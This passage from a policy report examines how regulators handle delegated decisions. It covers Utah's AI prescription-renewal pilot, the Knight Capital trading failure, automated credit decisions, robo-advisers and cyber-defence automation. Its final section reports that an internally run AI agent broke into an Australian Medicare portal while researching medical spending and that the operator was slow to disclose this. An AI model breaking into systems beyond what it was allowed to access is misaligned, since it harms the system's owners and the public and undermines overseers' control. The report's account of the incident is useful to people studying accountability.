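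The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the 250-prescription requirement applies to each class, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. That is an improvement, but drugs in the same class can carry very different risks. Apixaban is in the same class as aspirin, so 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin could, in principle, qualify apixaban for phase two. The office should count renewals separately for each of the riskiest drugs.

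Doctronic has to send the office a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and refused requests, the rate of agreement between the AI and doctors, complaints, and a random sample of anonymised cases. It must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". This requirement could miss many cases of harm. If a patient bleeds internally and goes to an emergency department, the doctors there may not know that an AI renewed her prescription, and may have no particular reason to tell Doctronic. To count such cases reliably, the state would have to follow up the patients itself or match them to hospital records.

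### Who answers for a renewal

Utah waived some licensing rules but did not change the law on compensation. An injured patient can still seek any legal remedy from Doctronic that she could have sought without the agreement. The company must also cover any claims or costs that its work under the agreement causes the office or the licensing division.

Every renewal goes out under the name of a licensed doctor, whom the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But in the agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relied on the AI, served only as the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

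The division has given up its power to discipline doctors over these renewals. This probably makes little difference in phase one, when a doctor reviews each renewal. In phases two and three, he may never see a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The patient might still be able to sue him, but without the possibility of discipline he is much less accountable. This is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched".

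A fair argument for the waiver is that it would be harsh to take away a doctor's licence for using a system exactly as the state had approved. But under the waiver, the doctor's name on a prescription should not be taken as a sign that he made a judgement about the patient, any more than the signatures of Cigna's doctors should have been. It would be more honest to put the company's name on the prescription and make the company answer to the division.

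Doctronic's terms of service were another problem. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now prohibits companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against it or set aside their own funds.

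### Doctronic's 500 cases

The main evidence Doctronic gave the state was a study by its own staff, which compared the AI's conclusions with the doctors' in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and considered the AI better in 36.1% of them. The company also reported no "clinical hallucinations", meaning invented medical information.

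Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the Department of Commerce, which houses the office. They are respectable but have little to do with renewals. Unlike a patient with a sore throat, a patient who has taken apixaban for two years already knows what is wrong. The danger in renewing her prescription is that something has changed since her last appointment, and the study did not test whether the AI would notice.

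Agreement is also weak evidence of safety. The treatment plans almost always matched, even in most of the cases where the diagnoses differed. That may be because many urgent-care complaints need much the same treatment, or because the standard for a match was loose. Finding no hallucinations in 500 cases is also consistent with a true rate of 0.6%. No independent reviewers had checked the paper when the state relied on it. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

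### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The letter and the state both give its date as 20 April 2026, although the Associated Press dated it to March. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without that, it said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

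The state refused the next day. The heads of the office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal. In a footnote, they also rebuked the board for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

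That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not address the board's main worry about an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Addressing that would take evidence from phase one, judged against a standard set in advance. The board also had a legitimate complaint about procedure. The process was less open than the full Wingspread statement would require, and it is hard to see why the state consulted outside specialists but not its own medical board. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

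Blood thinners are the clearest example of what could go wrong. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, pointed out that they become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The chatbot asks about changes, but a patient with an early ulcer may not know she has one, or may not connect her stomach pain with her heart medicine.

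In May the office proposed much tighter rules for these drugs. Before each renewal, the AI would ask the patient about signs of bleeding, planned surgery and new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and would send her to a doctor if she answered "yes" to any question. Her first renewal would last only 30 days. She would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. These precautions are well chosen because they give the doctor information that does not come from the chatbot. But when the office later listed its changes to the contract, it included only the new way of counting prescriptions and the removal of two drugs, flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

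### Access and missing records

The best argument for the pilot is that many people in Utah struggle to see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Rural counties typically have fewer than one provider for every 1,000 residents, and a few have none. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may miss doses while she waits weeks for an appointment, which raises her risk of a stroke. Sunstein thought people overlook this kind of harm.

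The size of the benefit is much less certain. Both the company and the state cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting the prescription. He included people who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them. Nobody knows how many of the rest would use a chatbot.

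Critics wanted the state to require access to patients' full medical records, because Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not her kidney function, her blood pressure or the reason a specialist told her to stop taking something. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a video visit with a doctor, and recording why any decline. The other options it compared were requiring one or the other and changing nothing.

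The office's main reason was that ordinary practice is less careful than the critics assumed. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office was right to compare the AI with ordinary practice, because the alternative is often a hurried review by a doctor or no access to one.

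The office admitted, however, that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic serves patients with long-term illnesses. The office also argued that the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, but this is hard to accept because the list includes metformin and several statins. The memorandum itself gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a record. A reasonable compromise would be to require recent test results for the drugs that need them and only encourage access to records for the others.

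### What the first months showed

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the AI and a doctor disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

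In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations approved 91% of them. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

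Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72, including about two that neither doctor approved. It also escalated about nine that a doctor would have approved. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise the rate of agreement. If second doctors had also checked the approved renewals, they would presumably have objected to some.

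Utah set no pass mark for Doctronic. For its newer pilots, in which an AI starts treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would fail that test on the measure that gives 91% and pass on the one that gives 97%. Because the state did not choose a measure beforehand, it now has to choose knowing which one favours the company.

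The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention an ulcer, the doctor and the AI would probably both approve the drug and count as agreeing. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible, but it has the same limitation if the doctors all relied on the AI's questions.

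Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save some patients an unnecessary consultation, but it would also change the system that doctors have been checking. The state should treat the adjusted system as new and restart the count of renewals checked by doctors.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so the AI had not yet renewed a prescription in Utah without a doctor's approval. *Fierce Healthcare* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal. The pilot's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the office.

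### From renewals to first prescriptions

The state has also approved other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. In October 2026 Utah let an AI issue initial prescriptions for the first time. Nolla Health's app diagnoses acne from photographs of the face and the patient's answers to set questions, then chooses from approved creams and gels. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that subscriptions start at $4.99 a month.

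According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app will prescribe by itself and doctors will review its prescriptions daily. After that, they will review a weekly sample. The app cannot prescribe tablets, and it excludes patients under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding women, and people with severe acne. If a patient is seriously injured, the state must be told within 24 hours, and doctors will go back to approving every prescription in advance.

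Nolla's first prescriptions for acne creams are probably no riskier than renewals, even though the AI also makes the diagnosis. A mistake would most likely cause irritated skin or a few wasted months, and the patient can stop using the cream, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. The office says it becomes less willing to test an AI as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. By that rule, Nolla's acne creams are a better place to start than several of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

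The programme is likely to grow. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 new proposals, and that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment.

### Should AI assist doctors or hold a licence?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, opposed the Utah pilot from the start. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without proper oversight by a doctor put patients at risk, because medicine requires "judgment, context, and accountability". In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors, not decide for them. Phase one of the Doctronic pilot arguably complies with this policy, but phases two and three would not.

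An advantage of the policy is that it keeps someone in charge who can examine the patient and whom a regulator can discipline. But it assumes that a doctor who approves the machine's recommendations is really deciding, and the evidence on automation bias casts doubt on that. Applied strictly, the policy would also rule out autonomous eye screening, which met its targets in a proper trial and reaches patients who might otherwise go untested. A single rule for all of medicine seems too broad because tasks differ so much in risk and in how easily someone can check the result.

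PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have introduced bills to license AI systems that diagnose or prescribe without supervision, and require them to be audited. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Adam Meier, the institute's director of health policy, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their incomes. Doctors and AI companies both have an interest in the outcome, but that does not determine whether a chatbot should renew apixaban prescriptions.

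A better argument for licensing is that it could hold every company to one public standard, and a regulator could withdraw a company's licence. Utah currently negotiates a separate agreement with each company, with its own list of drugs and its own targets. Bressman, who does not oppose AI prescribing, compares this situation with medicine in the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards. Utah is considering a model in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would then supervise the AI through a "digital residency", like that of a newly qualified doctor.

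The comparison with doctors can mislead, however. A medical licence covers a wide range of work because doctors have broad training and can usually recognise when a case is beyond them. A program that renews blood-pressure drugs well may be bad at diagnosing chest pain, and its next version may behave differently. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover a particular task and version and set a required level of performance. The company would have to hold it, so that revoking it would penalise someone. Such a licence would be closer to the FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR than to a medical licence.

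A state licence might not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told *ASCO AI in Oncology* that states can waive their own requirements but not federal ones. If Nolla's app is legally a medical device, the company may need the FDA's permission even with Utah's agreement. The same question applies to Doctronic, and so far the FDA has not required either company to answer it.

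## Delegating financial decisions: trading, credit and advice

Nobody could approve every order that a trading system sends, whereas a doctor could, at some cost, approve every prescription that Utah's chatbot renews. Trading software splits a large order into many small ones and sends them to several exchanges in a fraction of a second, and the price may have changed before a person has read the first one. A clerk who approved one trade every five seconds would need about three working years to approve the 4 million trades that one American broker's software made in 45 minutes in 2012.

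Lenders delegated credit decisions to scoring formulas early because they make huge numbers of similar decisions and eventually learn which borrowers repaid. This let them build and check formulas long before anyone could do the same for medical diagnoses.

People can't approve trades one by one, so they control trading software by setting limits beforehand, such as the largest order it may send or the most money the firm may have at risk. They also need a way to stop the software.

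### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 is unusually well documented because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described it in the order that ended its case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

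Knight's order router took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until each customer had the shares they wanted. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

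In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this probably revealed very little, because the exchange's programme had not started and the code had no real orders to process.

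At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

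Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. But their monitoring program did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

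By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $170,000 for each second of the failure. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. By the time of the penalty, its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

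### Limits, tests and a way to stop

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule of 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders with an abnormal price or size, apparent duplicates, and any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the rule.

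| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Limit on an order's price | A cap that did not cover the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened |
| Check for duplicate orders | No comparison between the orders entering the router and those leaving it |
| Limit on the firm's total exposure | No firm-wide limit that could block orders; a $2 million limit on the account where the shares built up, not connected to the router |
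| Review of new code | One technician, with no second check |
| Procedure for stopping | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

The $2 million limit could have prevented almost all of the damage. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Even a very alert supervisor who took two minutes to notice the problem and disconnect the router would have allowed losses of about $20 million.

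European rules, in force since January 2018, are more specific. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially changing it, and then release it under cautious limits on the number and value of its orders. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a kill function, which immediately cancels every order not yet carried out. The American rule does not mention a kill function, though the SEC criticised Knight for not telling its engineers when to disconnect.

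A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would have kept whatever it had bought before someone used it. Testing Knight's new code would probably have found nothing wrong, because the code worked on all seven servers that had it. A colleague comparing all eight servers would have found in minutes that one lacked the new code.

Preset limits suit learned systems particularly well because they work even if nobody understands how the software chose its trades. But they detect only the problems they measure, so a model that loses a little on each of a million ordinary-looking trades may stay within every limit for weeks. A limit that is too tight can also shut the software down on a volatile morning when customers most need to trade.

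### Credit scores and the right to a human decision

Knight bore most of the losses from its own mistake, but a mistake by a lender's software usually harms the applicant. A cap on the bank's total lending does not help a person it has wrongly refused, so the law gives rights to individual applicants.

In the European Union, the main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person significantly (Verfassungsblog 2023). TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the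 result.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a bank could avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase some of the data. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

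The court disagreed. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Calculating a score therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so applicants are protected even if they have never heard of it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. It left the German court to decide whether an exemption in German law covered SCHUFA.

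The judges worried that applicants would otherwise have no one to ask for an explanation. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it had made no decision. Developers usually know how a system works and deployers usually don't, and the ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that can do so.

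The meaning of drawing "strongly" on a score is less clear. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may be copying the score without thinking, or they may be reading each file carefully and finding that the score is nearly always right. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, and the agency can hardly tell which is happening because it sees neither the files nor the officers. A bank could also lower the rate by approving a few low-scoring applicants more or less at random, which would help nobody. Regulators would do better to examine what the loan officers read and how long they spend on it.

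In February 2025 the court added that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. A new EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for a person to review an automated assessment of their creditworthiness. That right will do little for borrowers if the reviewer shows the automation bias that doctors have shown in experiments. Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules with a 2025 law that allows most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards such as human review on request.

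### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American federal law gives loan applicants a right to the reasons for a refusal, but no general right to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either state the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough.

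The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, stated in 2022 that lenders have this duty to give reasons even if their model is too complex for them to understand. A lender that cannot find the reasons therefore cannot lawfully use the model. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders must not tick the nearest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. An agency can easily withdraw such guidance, and the bureau withdrew much of its guidance in 2025. But the duty itself is in the statute, so it remains unless Congress repeals it.

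The main reason for a refusal is hard to identify, even with a simple points system. Official commentary on the regulation lets a lender compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. If an applicant needs 70 points but gets only 20 for the length of his credit history and 30 for his card balances, the main reason may depend on which group the lender chooses.

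| | Credit history | Card balances |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 35 | 38 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 55 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, the applicant lost 15 points on his credit history and 8 on his card balances, so the main reason is his short history. Compared with all applicants, he lost 18 and 25, so the main reason is his balances. Both answers are legitimate, but the second is more useful to him because he can pay off a card this year and cannot make his credit history older. With a learned model, the factors also affect one another, which gives the lender even more freedom in choosing how to identify the main reason.

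Giving applicants the reasons for a decision can still catch errors that human review may miss. An applicant who learns that the bank refused him over an unpaid debt can tell at once if the debt belongs to someone with a similar name. A loan officer reading the same file would have no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

### Can software owe a client loyalty?

A financial adviser owes clients a duty of care, which includes learning enough about them to give suitable advice, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting the adviser's own interests ahead of theirs. Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, usually give clients a questionnaire and then choose and manage their investments.

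Software can do much of what careful financial advice requires, and it doesn't skip questions out of tiredness or haste. But it uses only the information its questionnaire collects. If the questionnaire covers age, income and attitude to risk but not debt, the software may recommend that a client put $8,000 into shares when he owes $8,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. Paying off the card would save him about $2,000 a year without risk, and a competent human adviser would probably have asked about debts.

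Loyalty is harder to attribute to a program. Unlike a human adviser, it has no money of its own and cannot be tempted by a commission, but its owner can build a conflict of interest into it. In June 2022 the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over its robo-adviser, which held part of each client's portfolio in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that this would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, while Schwab profited by lending the cash out through its bank. Schwab did not admit or deny this. If the SEC was right, the disloyalty was Schwab's, because the software worked as Schwab had designed it to.

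In practice, the firm owes both duties, because a program cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. SEC staff told robo-advisers in 2017 that those registered as investment advisers have the same duties as human advisers. In 2024, the EU's securities regulator similarly said that a firm's management is responsible for decisions made with AI tools, including tools from outside suppliers.

This works only if a regulated firm is involved. Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 26% of people trust general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realise that they would have no access to the formal routes for redress. Only 9% use traditional advisers. British law regulates financial advice that amounts to a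 personal recommendation, and banks often keep their answers general to avoid making one. A woman who asks about her pension may therefore get a cautious, general answer from her bank and a detailed, personal one from a chatbot whose developer may owe her no duty as an adviser.

There is a good case for letting such chatbots answer. Most people will never pay an adviser, and Mills estimates that savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Even mediocre advice could help many of them. But it seems reasonable to give chatbots more freedom to advise on moving savings to a better account, which is easy to reverse, than on transferring a pension, which may not be. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' advice, but a disclaimer will not compensate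 someone who has already given up a good pension.

### Making a named manager answerable

Chief executives of American brokers must certify each year that their firms' controls comply with the market access rule. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice that this differed from certifying compliance.

Britain's senior managers regime tries to strengthen this kind of responsibility by requiring a named manager for each important area of a firm. The regulator must approve the manager, and the firm must set out her duties in writing. If the firm breaks the rules in her area, the regulator can discipline her personally, provided it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

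The regime already covers technology failures. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the supplier was ready. A manager who buys an AI system is in a similar position and could not expect to be excused because someone else built it.

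Mills uses the same five roles as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer, to find where the regime becomes hard to apply. He thinks it works well as long as a person makes each decision. It is harder to apply when people only approve what the machine has prepared, and hardest when they only observe, because a manager may struggle to show that she had meaningful control.

Critics can therefore argue that the regime may punish a manager for something she could not have prevented, since the model may change after she approves it or a supplier may refuse to reveal how it works. Sensible managers might then reject useful systems, leaving customers with slower and possibly worse decisions. Mills, however, argues that personal accountability stops firms from treating penalties as a cost of doing business. It also gives at least one senior person a strong reason to ask difficult questions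 before the firm switches the system on.

The case for keeping the regime seems stronger, mainly because it requires reasonable steps, not perfect results. A manager who tested a system properly and set working limits should be safe even if it fails. But nobody has said clearly what the reasonable steps are. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, but Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they reveal little about what the regulator expects. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime itself will not change, although the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous systems.

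The Knight case suggests that, at a minimum, a second person should check every change, limits should be able to block orders, and staff should know who may switch the system off. Many firms may not have reached even this basic standard. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A manager whose firm wrote a policy but didn't monitor the system would have a weak defence.

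### Agents that trade, pay and advise

In the same survey, British firms were still cautious about AI agents. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. In EY's survey of business and government leaders, more than twice that share let agents start financial transactions. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but regulated firms may well be more careful because they know who will answer for a mistake.

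In November 2026 the FCA set out what it expects of firms that use AI agents. Albu reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, whether they built or bought the system, and must understand how much autonomy it has. Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. Companies that call themselves technology providers may still need authorisation if their agents make payments or give financial advice. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

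American and European authorities have relied more on existing rules. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that firms might struggle to reconstruct what an agent had done. Until the delayed AI Act rules apply, EU lenders' main obligations on automated credit scoring come from data protection and consumer credit law.

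The Bank of England is worried about the combined effects of AI agents. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said agents in trading and payments could amplify volatility and might require new rules. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each one was working as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If savers' agents all found the same better interest rate and moved a tenth of the £300 billion in low-interest accounts in one afternoon, every saver would gain, but the banks that lost the deposits would have to replace £30 billion by the evening.

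Testing each agent separately would not reveal this danger, and limits like those Knight lacked might not prevent it, since every transfer could be small and properly authorised. Members of Parliament accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, a criticism the Bank rejected in April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's plans to test for herding, in which many agents react to the same news in the same way. The Bank is also running simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. The committee believes critical financial functions still make limited use of agents, so there is time to learn from these simulations. Exchanges can already pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast, but banks have no comparable automatic pause for withdrawals.

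## Delegating security decisions: cyber defence, policing and the use of force

A mistaken security decision can disconnect a hospital's computers, put an innocent man in a cell or kill a pilot, whereas a mistake by a bank's software usually costs somebody money. The usual argument for delegating security decisions to machines is speed, but some are much less urgent than others.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Who answers for it |
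|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer that may be infected | Seconds | Usually, within minutes | The organisation's head of security |
| Arresting a suspect after a face match | Days or months | Only partly, because release does not give back the time in a cell | The detective and the police department |
| Firing at an approaching aircraft or missile | About a minute | No | The crew and their commanders |

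Cyber defence decisions are the easiest of these to delegate because they are urgent and usually reversible. Police rarely need to hurry an arrest for an old theft. Air defence decisions are the hardest because a crew has very little time and cannot undo the damage after a missile hits.

### Blocking an attack before anyone reads the alarm

Security software looks for signs of an attack, such as a program that suddenly encrypts hundreds of files. Many organisations let it respond by itself. It can block a connection, stop a program, or cut a computer off from everything except the security team's console. An analyst can then investigate and reconnect the computer if nothing is wrong.

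Cyber defenders delegate security decisions to machines because attacks can spread faster than people can react. In 2017, the NotPetya malware took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. Attackers are also using AI to find weaknesses faster. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80%.

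Whether the software should act alone depends on the cost of a false alarm and the cost of delay. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the extra damage if the software waits for an analyst, and *F* the cost of isolating a healthy computer. Immediate isolation is cheaper on average if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 computers and one of them becomes infected each day. The software detects 95% of infections and raises a false alarm on one healthy computer in 1,000 each day. It therefore raises about ten false alarms for each real one, so *p*, the probability that an alarm is real, is about 9%.

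If isolating a healthy office laptop wastes $200 of work and a delay in isolating a compromised one costs $20,000, the software should isolate the laptop whenever *p*, the probability that it is compromised, is above 1%. The hospital should therefore let the software act alone, even though it will be wrong about ten times in eleven. But for the server that holds drug records, a false alarm might cost $50,000, counting the harm to patients, and a delay $200,000. The threshold is then 20%, which is higher than the one-in-eleven chance that the alert is real, so the software should alert an analyst instead. Hospitals should keep a list of machines that the software may never isolate by itself.

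The calculation treats false alarms as separate events, but one faulty update can cause thousands at once. In April 2010 an update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake an essential Windows file for a virus and remove it from computers in many countries. Staff had to repair many of these computers by hand, which takes longer than the minute needed to reconnect a laptop. Some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who had no serious injuries.

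A cap on how many computers the software may isolate in an hour would limit such damage, much as an exposure limit would have limited Knight Capital's losses. But a fast-spreading attack also sets off many alarms at once, so a cap would stop the software when the hospital most needs it. The software should therefore call an analyst immediately, day or night, when it reaches the cap. The head of security can reasonably be asked to defend their choice of cap and exempt machines, but nobody could defend each of the software's decisions.

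### The Medicare breach and the delay in reporting it

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

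Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell Australia (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
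| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

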